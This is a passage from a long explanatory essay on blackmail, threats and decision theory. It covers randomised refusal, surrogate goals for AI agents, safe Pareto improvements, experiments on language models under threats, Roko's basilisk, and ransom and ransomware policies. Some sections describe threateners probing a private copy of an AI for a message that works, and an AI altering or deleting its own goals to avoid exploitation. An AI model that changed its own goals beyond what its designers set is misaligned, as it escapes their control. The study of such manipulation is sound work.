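Her average payoff is less than the coin toss's average of 2 when *q* is below about 97.1 per cent. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, she averages 1.85, so she would have done better to accept the coin toss. He averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving but much better than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

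The margin is narrow, because if he swerved 98 per cent of the time, she would average 2.9 and gain from her commitment. Swerving 90 per cent of the time would deter her more safely, since she would average −5.5, but he would average −10.9 against someone who drove straight regardless.

The same method works for dividing money. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If the second player thinks $5 each is fair and the first offers him $4, he can accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by being unfair. If she thought her offer was fair, the deal still goes through more than 80% of the time. When an AI mistakes a fair offer for an unfair one, it therefore loses less by randomising like this than by always refusing.

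The fair outcome with a blackmailer is that nothing happens, which is worth 0 to her. An AI that pays with probability *q* deters her if *q* is less than C/(C + D), the probability at which she breaks even. For Alice's button, that is only a third. If Bob pays 30 per cent of the time and Alice threatens him anyway, he loses $7,300 on average, not much less than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing. Randomising saves far more in Mechanical Blackmail, where the threatener would lose much more by carrying out the threat. But an AI needs some idea of the threatener's costs to choose *q*, and without one it is safer always refusing.

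Retro Blackmail poses the same problem here as it does for a ban. If a CDT agent can change its odds after the theft, it has a reason to raise its chance of paying to 100 per cent. Even if the odds are fixed, the agent must also be unable to repeat the random draw when the result is to refuse.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* makes the harm from a threat fall on something that the AI's owner doesn't mind losing, whereas other designs try to discourage threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

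*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has an AI agent run part of his business. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob could have told his agent beforehand to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending $100 on attacks. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

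In the virus case, the owner could make the AI as averse to the researcher destroying $150 million of her own money as it is to a crash. This design doesn't stop Retro Blackmail, because if the researcher switches to that threat and the AI pays, she still gets her $100 million. If she predicts perfectly and never threatens an AI that would refuse, the design saves the owner nothing. It helps only when she makes a threat and the AI refuses, which can happen because a prediction was wrong or because both sides committed themselves too early.

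Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* sets out several conditions for the design to work. His example is a woman who makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that people will threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill her. The goal should be something that almost never comes up otherwise, or she will waste effort on it. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she minds such spheres only if someone makes them to carry out a threat.

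The goal also has to be separate from what she really values. If she chose preventing murder, a threat to kill her would threaten both that goal and her life. Baumann adds that the goal should ideally have no upper limit, for example if she dislikes larger spheres more. Someone who wants to make a more serious threat can then threaten a bigger sphere and doesn't need to threaten her life as well.

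The threatener must also believe that the AI has the new goal. Otherwise she threatens the original one, and the AI responds as it would have without the change. Once the AI has adopted the new goal, it has a reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of it can use it in a threat. Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand or building in the goal from the start. He expects that threateners may eventually be able to check for the goal by running a faithful simulation of the AI.

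Finally, the new threat and the old one should be equally attractive to the threatener. If the new one is cheaper or more likely to succeed, she will make more threats, and if it is worse for her, she will go back to the old one. This balance is hard to keep because costs change, for instance when the price of platinum falls. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that in most cases the threatener or the target doesn't know exactly how the two threats compare.

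Oesterheld and colleagues therefore want the agent to give in equally often to both kinds of threat. Alice then has no reason to prefer burning money, so she might still threaten Bob with advertisements. Bob could encourage her to threaten to burn money instead by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his real interests. But if she didn't notice the surrogate goal, he would be more likely to suffer from the advertisements.

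Neutrality also makes retaliation less likely. Baumann worries that threateners might punish an AI for adopting a refusal policy, to discourage others from doing the same, and that the punishment would harm what the AI's owner really values. Threateners lose nothing when an AI adopts a surrogate goal, so they don't have this reason to punish it. He suggests installing a surrogate goal before trying anything threateners would dislike, so that any later punishment falls on the surrogate instead.

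An AI given a surrogate goal, such as preventing the creation of a particular sphere, might not keep it. The AI would now see the sphere's creation as a disaster, so it might adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, or delete its concern for spheres so that nobody could exploit it. Baumann proposes making the AI care about keeping its current goals. He thinks an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) would not need this, because it could follow a policy of taking threats against the surrogate goal seriously.

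A CDT agent has no reason to adopt the goal after the theft. Adopting it cannot affect the researcher's copy, and its only effect might be to make the agent pay in response to a harmless threat it could have ignored. Designers therefore have to put the goal in the original code.

Surrogate goals are also harder to use in groups. Baumann imagines that the woman's relatives also want her to live and that each adopts a different surrogate goal. The threatener might then prefer a death threat, because it would still put pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere would affect only her. The relatives would need to coordinate their surrogate goals.

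Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation the owner would welcome. For example, the AI might be built to avoid large gifts being made to a charity its owner supports, so a threatener who carried out a threat to make such a gift would do some good. He calls this version particularly brittle.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, where "Pareto" means that someone gains and nobody loses. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes this as replacing one game with another whose outcome is better for the players, without having to know how they would play either. This is useful when each side expects to win a confrontation, because they will then disagree about whether any particular settlement is an improvement.

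*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyzes a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second player 0. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so he would never concede without an agreement.

The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices together. A binding contract then determines what they do and who pays whom. If the first player wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives him 3 of her 8, so they end with 5 and 3. If both wrote "dare", the contract randomises between a real crash and both swerving, which gives each −2 on average.

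| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. If they choose as they would have in the original game, nobody is worse off and at least one player is better off. This holds whatever they choose, so they don't have to agree about who would have backed down.

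The result requires that the players can make joint commitments that neither can break, and that they treat games with the same structure alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second condition as a formal assumption. That assumption could fail if a player dared more often because crashes had become less damaging.

A surrogate goal could fail in the same way. If Alice starts her machine and Bob commits to refusing, she ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing. She would also end with $9,500 if she burned $500 of her own money and left his alone. But if Bob refuses more often once the penalty no longer harms him, she does better to go back to the button.

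*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each side keeps the program it would have used anyway and adds a procedure for renegotiating. If the original programs would produce a wasteful conflict, the added procedures replace it with an outcome better for both sides.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that safe improvements depend heavily on what the players can put into a contract. If the players can also sell an outsider a security whose value depends on the game's result, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made improvements considerably larger and more frequent.

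The contract's main drawback for a blackmail victim is that it preserves the threatener's advantage, since whoever would have won the original confrontation still wins under the contract. Two AIs with roughly equal power might well sign it, but an AI that could have deterred the threat would do better to refuse.

### Keeping the code secret

An owner can also keep the AI's code and weights secret. A threatener then can't try out threats on a private copy, but she also can't see that the AI would refuse, so its refusal doesn't deter her. An owner who relies entirely on secrecy might therefore prefer an AI that gives in, and would then be very vulnerable to threats if the code leaked.

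In Retro Blackmail, secrecy protects the AI only until someone has the original version. Making later versions secret after that does not help. A surrogate goal also loses its value if no outsider can verify it.

Secrecy can also prevent the AI from making useful agreements. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both spend on the climate, but only 30,000 if both clean streets. Yet each fund does better by cleaning streets, whatever the other does. If AI systems run the funds and can read each other's code, each can make its climate spending conditional on the other's. If their code is secret, they need another way to check what the other will do.

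A developer could publish the rules that its AI follows but keep the weights private. Outsiders would then need a reason to believe that the AI obeys the rules. They could rely on an auditor with access to the weights, or send the AI a limited number of threats and see how it responds.

### What threats in prompts do to language models

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in May 2025 that AI models tend to do better when people threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim and the similar belief that offering a tip helps. According to Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026), five models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions from two difficult benchmarks under nine variations of the prompt, with nearly 5,000 trials for each prompt and model.

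Meincke and colleagues found that neither threats nor tips meaningfully affected overall performance. Results on single questions sometimes changed a great deal, improving by up to 36 per cent according to Search Engine Journal, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help with.

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) found larger effects on style. Of 3,390 responses, 176 (5.2 per cent) showed significant gains under threat, mostly because they were longer, more detailed or more formal. Threats had negative effects in about a third of conditions, including a 56 per cent drop in one measure of how certain the answers sounded.

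These experiments provide little evidence about blackmail. The models would have done the tasks anyway, so the threats could change how well they performed but could not extract anything the models would otherwise have withheld.

In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspended a campaign. The researchers suggest this happens because models learn from text in which there is usually some reason why even an odd threat works.

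The researchers then rewrote their prompts so that the models would sometimes give in to real threats and ignore pointless ones. This was necessary for studying surrogate goals, because a model that always refuses already treats every threat alike. The rates in their main experiment therefore don't show how often these models would normally give in.

### Whether models treat a copy's choice as linked to their own

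An AI can refuse in Retro Blackmail only if it assumes that a copy of it will choose as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested a similar assumption in a Prisoner's Dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). They told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and collected 10 answers from each model at each level.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cooperated more as similarity rose, and all six always cooperated by 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at higher levels. Two of the newer models therefore always defected at 100 per cent, the level most like Retro Blackmail.

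Models that defected often reasoned that they had no control over the other player, as a CDT agent would. Those that cooperated tended to treat the similarity score as the chance that the other player would choose as they did. They mostly explained their choice as the best way to increase their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare.

Wording also affected the results. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated to some extent even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A threatener with a private copy could look for wording that makes a model treat her prediction as unrelated to its choice.

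Kundu and colleagues also quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. But favouring EDT doesn't imply refusing blackmail. Although EDT links an agent's choice to its copy's, an EDT agent that decides act by act pays once the demand has arrived.

The test that Anthropic used can barely separate EDT from theories that, unlike EDT, recommend refusing threats. People who worked on the test say in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on the model, that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of its questions. One of them examined some of the questions and found 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. FDT gave the same answer as EDT on 13 of these, and EDT differed from both FDT and an updateless version of EDT on only 2. The test's makers tentatively plan to add questions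 that measure updatelessness separately.

Informal tests have a similar problem. The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem, as models had in a similar test in June 2025. The 2026 models also chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. FDT recommends both choices. But many defenders of EDT say that it also recommends smoking in realistic versions of the problem, so the answers don't show which theory the models are closer to. Taking one box also doesn't show that a model would refuse to pay a blackmailer, because a blackmail victim already knows that the threat has been made.

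Later training can also change a model's views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played the Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin and learned from the rewards. In 1,000 samples afterwards, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory the correct theory. A developer who had trained an AI to resist threats would need to test it again after further training of this kind.

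### Testing surrogate goals in language models

For their main experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn an equal sum of its own money in the surrogate version. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured whether the models gave in to both equally often.

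One study compared four methods of giving a model a surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses.

The other two methods split the task into three steps. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites the message in a fresh session so that the threat is an ordinary one. In a third session, it responds to the rewritten message without knowing that the original threat was harmless. One of the two methods used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the rewriting.

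Fine-tuning matched the two kinds of response most closely, with the three-step method just behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't.

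These results come from models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and it refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method gave usable responses in just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real target might respond to hostile advertisements by running its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to someone who burns money would be.

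The experiment also didn't test how the threatener would respond. A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes he has it and changes her threat, but the scenarios fixed her threat in advance. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an AI with each kind of threat. Refusal policies need a similar test, in which one agent can examine another before deciding whether to threaten it. Counting how often the first agent threatens payers and refusers would give estimates of *p* and *r* for real systems.

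## Do the conclusions hold for humans, who cannot be simulated exactly?

Nobody can simulate a person a thousand times and count how often they pay a blackmailer. How much this matters depends on the kind of blackmail. In Retro Blackmail, the threatener needs an early copy of her target, which nobody has for a human. An ordinary blackmailer only needs to tell, somewhat better than chance, which people would refuse.

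In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied points out that someone who resolves today to refuse blackmail is still exposed to a threatener who based her forecast on an earlier version of them. Full functional decision theory (FDT) would cover that forecast too, but a commitment that starts today does not. The difference matters only if the threatener knew the earlier person well enough to predict whether they would later adopt full FDT or the very similar commitment. Schmied finds this hard to imagine, so he thinks humans face almost no problem of this kind.

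Schmied at first allowed one exception. Some people think the universe is large enough to contain distant beings who reason as we do, and that our choices are therefore evidence about theirs. Schmied thought this might expose humans to something like Retro Blackmail. He withdrew the exception after a reader questioned it, because an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents can handle such cases without imagining any earlier commitment.

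A parent or an old friend comes closest to having an early copy of someone. She may predict well how a person she knew at 20 will behave at 40, but she might not know if the person has since resolved to refuse blackmail. If she then demanded money, expecting to be paid, refusing would only hurt the person, as it would an AI that its designers patched after an early copy was stolen. This is a reason to tell people about such a resolution, but the situation is rare enough that most people can ignore it.

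### How little a threatener needs to know

Soares thinks the argument about ordinary blackmail applies very widely to people. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, an essay on his blog, he argues that a choice resembles Newcomb's problem whenever other people learn about how someone decides through channels that person doesn't control. People form impressions of strangers almost at once and read facial expressions that are hard to suppress. They usually get to know each other before going into business together or sharing a home. When Soares worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he tailored his pitch to how he expected each one to decide.

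Soares's clearest example is a job interview. A candidate who looks confident on arrival gets a job worth $100,000, however they then behave. A candidate who looks shy gets nothing if they act timidly, and if they act boldly the interviewer laughs at them, which Soares values at −$10. People who will act timidly look shy, and people who will act boldly look confident. Once the interview has begun, a causal reasoner sees that acting boldly can only lose them $10, so they act timidly. They therefore looked shy on arrival and don't get the job. Their demeanour corresponds to the source code in Counterfactual Blackmail.

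The interviewer in this story knows very little about the candidate. Soares holds that this is often enough, because the reasoning that settles a simple choice is only a small part of a person's mind. Predicting what picture someone will draw might require a copy of their brain, but predicting whether they will pay a blackmailer may only require understanding how people like them think about threats. Many people think about threats in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein respond similarly to the objection that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves. They think it would be prudent to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even with an opponent who would match one's choice only 90 per cent of the time.

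Soares suggests treating a fallible predictor as someone who reasons correctly in some cases and might as well toss a coin in the rest. In a simple problem like this one, a blackmailer who is right about 70 per cent of people is equivalent to one who reads 40 per cent of them correctly and guesses about the other 60 per cent. If she reads a refuser correctly, she leaves them alone. If she is guessing, refusing has no effect on whether she makes the threat, and the target loses L instead of D. A human refuser's whole benefit therefore comes from the 40 per cent of cases in which she reads them correctly.

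### What a 70 per cent guess supports

Such a blackmailer threatens 70 per cent of payers and 30 per cent of refusers. By the threshold formula, refusing is the better policy only if the demand is more than three sevenths (about 43 per cent) of the loss. If exposure would cost someone $50,000, a policy of refusing costs them $15,000 on average. A policy of paying costs them $7,000 on average if the blackmailer asks for $10,000, and $21,000 if she asks for $30,000, so they should pay the smaller demand and refuse the larger.

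A blackmailer who knew how well she could read people would presumably keep her demands too small for the argument to favor refusing. The argument therefore gives humans some protection against large demands but little against small ones.

The 43 per cent figure may also be too favourable to refusal. It assumes that a blackmailer would treat someone who adopted a policy of refusing like other refusers, which depends on the signs the blackmailer goes by. Soares's own definition requires that a person who was going to act differently would have given off different signs. Nervousness might meet this condition if people look nervous because they expect to give in, but some people look nervous whatever they intend to do. If one of them resolved to refuse, and the blackmailer still threatened them half the time, refusing would be better only for demands above 71 per cent of the loss. So to decide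 what to do, a person would need to know whether their own decision shows, as well as how often threateners pick on payers and refusers.

Humans have one advantage over software, because a blackmailer cannot test messages on a private copy of them to find one that works. A person who would give in to one message in 1,000 is therefore, in practice, almost the same as one who always refuses.

### Doubts about how often the case arises

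Barnett agrees that predictors matter to humans in principle, but thinks that in practice they matter mostly to AI systems, because an AI is much more likely to share the world with copies that use its decision procedure and to have code that others can read and exploit. He also argues that someone deciding what to program into an AI can fairly dismiss a problem the AI will never face, but a theory of ideal rationality has to give the right answer to that problem too. A person who wants practical advice seems to be in the programmer's position, and so can disregard infallible blackmailers but not fallible ones.

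The abstract of a philosophy talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, goes further, arguing that cases in which the competing decision theories disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description. If the description of a blackmail case includes the victim's reputation, or how much they would hate to give in, a causal reasoner may refuse too, and then the theories no longer disagree.

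Schwarz says that Newcomb's problem practically never comes up in a world like ours, but he thinks that choices with the structure of blackmail or the Prisoner's Dilemma arguably come up a lot, and did so throughout human evolution. He denies that evolution had to give people something like FDT to cope with these choices. It could instead have made them proud or vengeful, or made them care about each other, and causal reasoners with those feelings would refuse to pay blackmailers and would cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas.

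Soares agrees that this is largely how people manage. He mentions reputation and a sense of honour or fairness, which change what people stand to gain or lose. He adds that these tools probably developed for repeated dealings in small groups, but often work between strangers who will never meet again. So he and Schwarz differ less about human behaviour than about how to describe it. Soares sees honour as a rough substitute for correct reasoning about predictors, while Schwarz thinks people who have it don't need any special reasoning. They would differ in practice over someone who felt no pride and faced a blackmailer who could read them well. Soares would still advise that person to refuse.

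### Translucent people and visible anger

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier calls people *translucent*, meaning that others can judge how they are disposed to act with less than certainty but better than by guessing. People therefore fall between a program with published code and an agent whose dispositions others can only guess.

He used the idea to ask when it benefits someone to be disposed to cooperate with other cooperators. Suppose each person gets 2/3 from mutual cooperation, 1/3 from no cooperation, 1 from exploiting someone and nothing from being exploited. If half the population are cooperators, a cooperator does better than an exploiter only if the chance that two cooperators recognise each other is more than three times the chance that an exploiter takes one of them in. This threshold has the same form as the one for refusing blackmail. In both cases, a disposition that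 looks disadvantageous at the moment of choice can benefit whoever has it, provided that other people detect it often enough relative to how often they make mistakes.

Translucency alone doesn't explain how someone could keep to a refusal that has become painful. The economist Robert Frank's explanation, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), is that emotions work as commitments. In one of his examples, an acquaintance would like to steal a man's $200 briefcase. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. If the owner cared only about money, he would not go to court, and a thief who knew this could take the briefcase safely. But if he were known to get angry enough to go to court anyway, he would probably never have to, because the thief would leave the briefcase alone.

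For this to work, the thief must be able to tell what sort of person he is dealing with. Frank points to signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as blushing and involuntary changes in the face and voice. He and two colleagues later had students talk to each other for half an hour before a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and the students did better than chance at predicting who would cooperate. That supports translucency in a friendly setting with small sums at stake. The experiment did not test whether people can recognise who would hold out against a ruinous threat, and most people have never faced one, so they have had no chance to show how they would respond.

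Anger protects people only roughly because an angry person, like a vengeful AI, refuses even threateners who choose their victims at random. Fear is as hard to hide as anger, so being translucent is a handicap for people whose fear shows that they are likely to pay.

Schmied thinks people can also bind themselves by deciding to. Someone who resolves at night to get up early may do so the next morning even if they don't feel like it. He concedes that nobody knows whether such a resolution would hold when a life was at stake. A threatener won't know either, and unless she believes the resolution will hold, she will treat the person who made it as someone who will give in.

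### Why imagined future AIs have no hold on people

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known they could help create it but hadn't, because people who foresaw the punishment would then help. The idea is known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, since only people who have thought about the AI could respond to the threat. It has badly frightened some readers. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong moderator's guide for them, reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky explained why he thinks the threat doesn't work.

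Yudkowsky first argues that an AI that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would have no reason to punish people for not helping. By the time the AI exists, punishing them would use up resources and could not change what they did. He admits that this argument isn't decisive, because a theory that tells an agent to cooperate with its copy can also allow for links between a later choice and an earlier one. He had proposed such a theory himself.

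Yudkowsky puts more weight on what the two sides would need to know about each other. The AI would do best if people believed it would punish them and so helped it, and it then punished no one. So it has a reason to follow through only if people can tell an AI that would punish them from one that would only let them think so. He says nobody on Earth, including himself, knows enough to get themselves blackmailed this way, even if they tried.

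In Counterfactual Blackmail, the target receives proof that the virus is out. The basilisk, by contrast, sends no message, so people know about the threat only through their own predictions of an AI that nobody has built. Those predictions would be the same whether or not the AI was going to punish them, so punishing them would gain it nothing, even if some of them had been frightened into helping. They don't need a carefully designed refusal policy to be safe, because they can't make the kind of prediction that would give the AI an incentive to punish them.

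One reader of the guide asked why the AI, whose existence might depend on people's help, wouldn't punish them anyway if doing so made that help even slightly more likely. Punishment could only make help more likely if people's expectations followed what the AI would actually do. Someone frightened by a story about an AI is responding to the story. They could just as easily imagine an AI that punished everyone who had helped, and they can't tell which of the two, if either, will exist.

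The guide also argues that modeling an AI in enough detail to bargain with it would take something like a planet-sized brain. That may exaggerate the difficulty, since Critch, in an essay the guide quotes, expects distant agents to rely on short proofs about each other, which need far less computation than simulations. Even so, a person can't prove anything about a program whose code nobody has written. Critch thinks people have long attempted a very rough version of this reasoning in moral philosophy, but there they ask which norms many kinds of agents would accept, and the answer doesn't show whether a particular AI would punish anyone. The guide adds that humans probably can't deal with distant superintelligences yet.

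Yudkowsky says he knows of further obstacles but left them out in case his reasoning had a flaw that someone could repair. His statement is therefore not a complete argument, though the lack of knowledge seems enough on its own. Another reader accepted the conclusion for humans but still worried about AI systems, which might one day know enough about each other to make and receive such threats. For people who can't stop thinking about the basilisk, the guide recommends sleep, exercise and talking to a friend or therapist rather than more decision theory.

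### Does refusing ransoms prevent kidnappings?

For decades, real extortionists have faced targets with announced policies of refusing to give in. The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, when the group Black September murdered the American ambassador to Sudan and his deputy. Officials defend the policy mainly as a deterrent.

The best statistical evidence that concessions encourage kidnappings comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). It sorts countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and models the number of kidnappings with an underlying rate that can shift at particular dates. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was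 26 to 57 per cent. An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that past concessions did the most to generate later kidnappings.

Other researchers have compared countries and not found the effect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) draws on a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage abroad since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. Britain refuses concessions as strictly as the United States, while France has often paid, yet Britain and France have similar populations and had almost the same number of citizens taken hostage. New America concludes that there is no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens are taken, and that kidnappings depend mostly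 on instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

These totals don't account for how many citizens of each country were living or travelling where kidnappers operate. Americans might have been taken even more often if their government had paid. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute in New York, reports signs that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls the evidence largely anecdotal. European governments also deny paying, which makes their policies hard to classify correctly. The statistical models have a weakness too, since the groups that kidnap many people may be the ones strong enough to win concessions.

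The findings may be compatible. A ransom can encourage kidnappers to take more Westerners, whatever their nationality. Concessions by one government would then raise the risk for everybody, and refusing would do little to protect a government's own citizens. In the formula, *p* and *r* would rise together. Countries would gain if they all refused, but each would have less reason to refuse alone.

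Refusing seems to greatly harm the hostages themselves. New America found that 43 per cent of American hostages had died, were still captive or remained unaccounted for, compared with 19 per cent of all Western hostages. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 25 per cent of Americans and 33 per cent of Britons went free, compared with 81 per cent of those from the rest of the European Union.

After a failed rescue in 2010, the French government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more raids, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the database date from that rescue or later. But a fifth of attempted raids against jihadist groups killed the hostage, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to the refusal to pay. France also continued to pay some ransoms.

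A rough calculation can combine these estimates by assuming that the figures for hostages of jihadist groups show what paying and refusing achieve, and by counting anyone who did not go free as a full loss. If paying makes kidnappings 64 to 87 per cent more frequent, refusing is the better policy only if a ransom, together with the harm it finances, is at least 21 to 27 per cent as bad as losing a hostage. If paying has no effect on frequency, the threshold rises to 56 per cent. Both thresholds probably make refusing look worse than it is, because some groups might have killed Americans whatever the US government offered. Still, the calculation suggests that even if refusing deters kidnapping quite strongly, deciding whether it is the better policy requires a judgement about what terrorists do with the money.

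Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, explains why deterrence might fail. His work for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, began in the 1970s with case studies of hostage-takings in nine countries. His team found little correlation between how governments negotiated and whether more kidnappings followed. He gives several possible reasons:

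- Kidnappers may not know what the American policy is.
- They may not believe it. The United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon, and American families and companies have always been free to pay. When a government rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere sometimes preferred to think that it had paid and was covering this up.
- They may not need the money. Some want publicity or a shield against attack, and some make demands that they expect a government to reject, so that they can blame it for the murders.

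A human institution can therefore announce a refusal policy and officially keep to it without others being able to read it as they can read published code. Jenkins thinks what happens to the kidnappers matters most. Kidnappings decline where the police catch kidnappers and break up their groups. This makes threats riskier for the people who make them, whether or not anyone pays, and doesn't require predicting what the victim will do.

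### Ransomware and payment bans

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files and demand money to restore them. Many victims have begun to refuse to pay. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, reported that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 25 per cent at the end of 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that total payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024.

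The attacks did not fall along with the payments. Gangs often publish the names of victims who won't pay, and they listed more of them in 2024 than in earlier years. One would expect this if gangs choose targets mainly by which systems they can get into. In that case, an organisation that intends to refuse gets attacked about as often as one that intends to pay, and refusing is better only when the demand is larger than the loss from refusing. An organisation that can restore its files from backups loses much less by refusing, so it may refuse without hoping to deter anyone.

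These figures are also hard to interpret. Coveware's clients are not a random sample of victims, and many organisations keep quiet about paying. Police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest gangs, in February 2024, which could have reduced payments even if victims were just as willing to pay. If gangs respond to falling revenue by attacking more organisations for smaller sums, victims' refusal to pay could be hurting them without yet reducing the number of attacks.

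A legal ban on ransom payments is meant to turn separate refusals into a policy that attackers can see. North Carolina prohibited its state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware gangs in 2021, and Florida passed a similar law the following year. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to extend a ban to the whole public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure. A ban makes refusal more believable because officials would have to break the law to pay. It also commits many possible victims at once, which matters if attackers respond to what a whole sector does rather than to the intentions of any single hospital or town.

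The two American bans are a poor test of whether this works. They cover relatively few organisations, and attacks vary a lot from year to year for other reasons. Gangs that scan the internet for vulnerable systems may not learn that a victim is a public body until they are inside. By then they have done the damage, and the ban can protect the next victim only if they remember that this one didn't pay. Like a government's record on hostages, a ban works through law and reputation, without anyone simulating the victim. A CDT agent can also take law and reputation into account.
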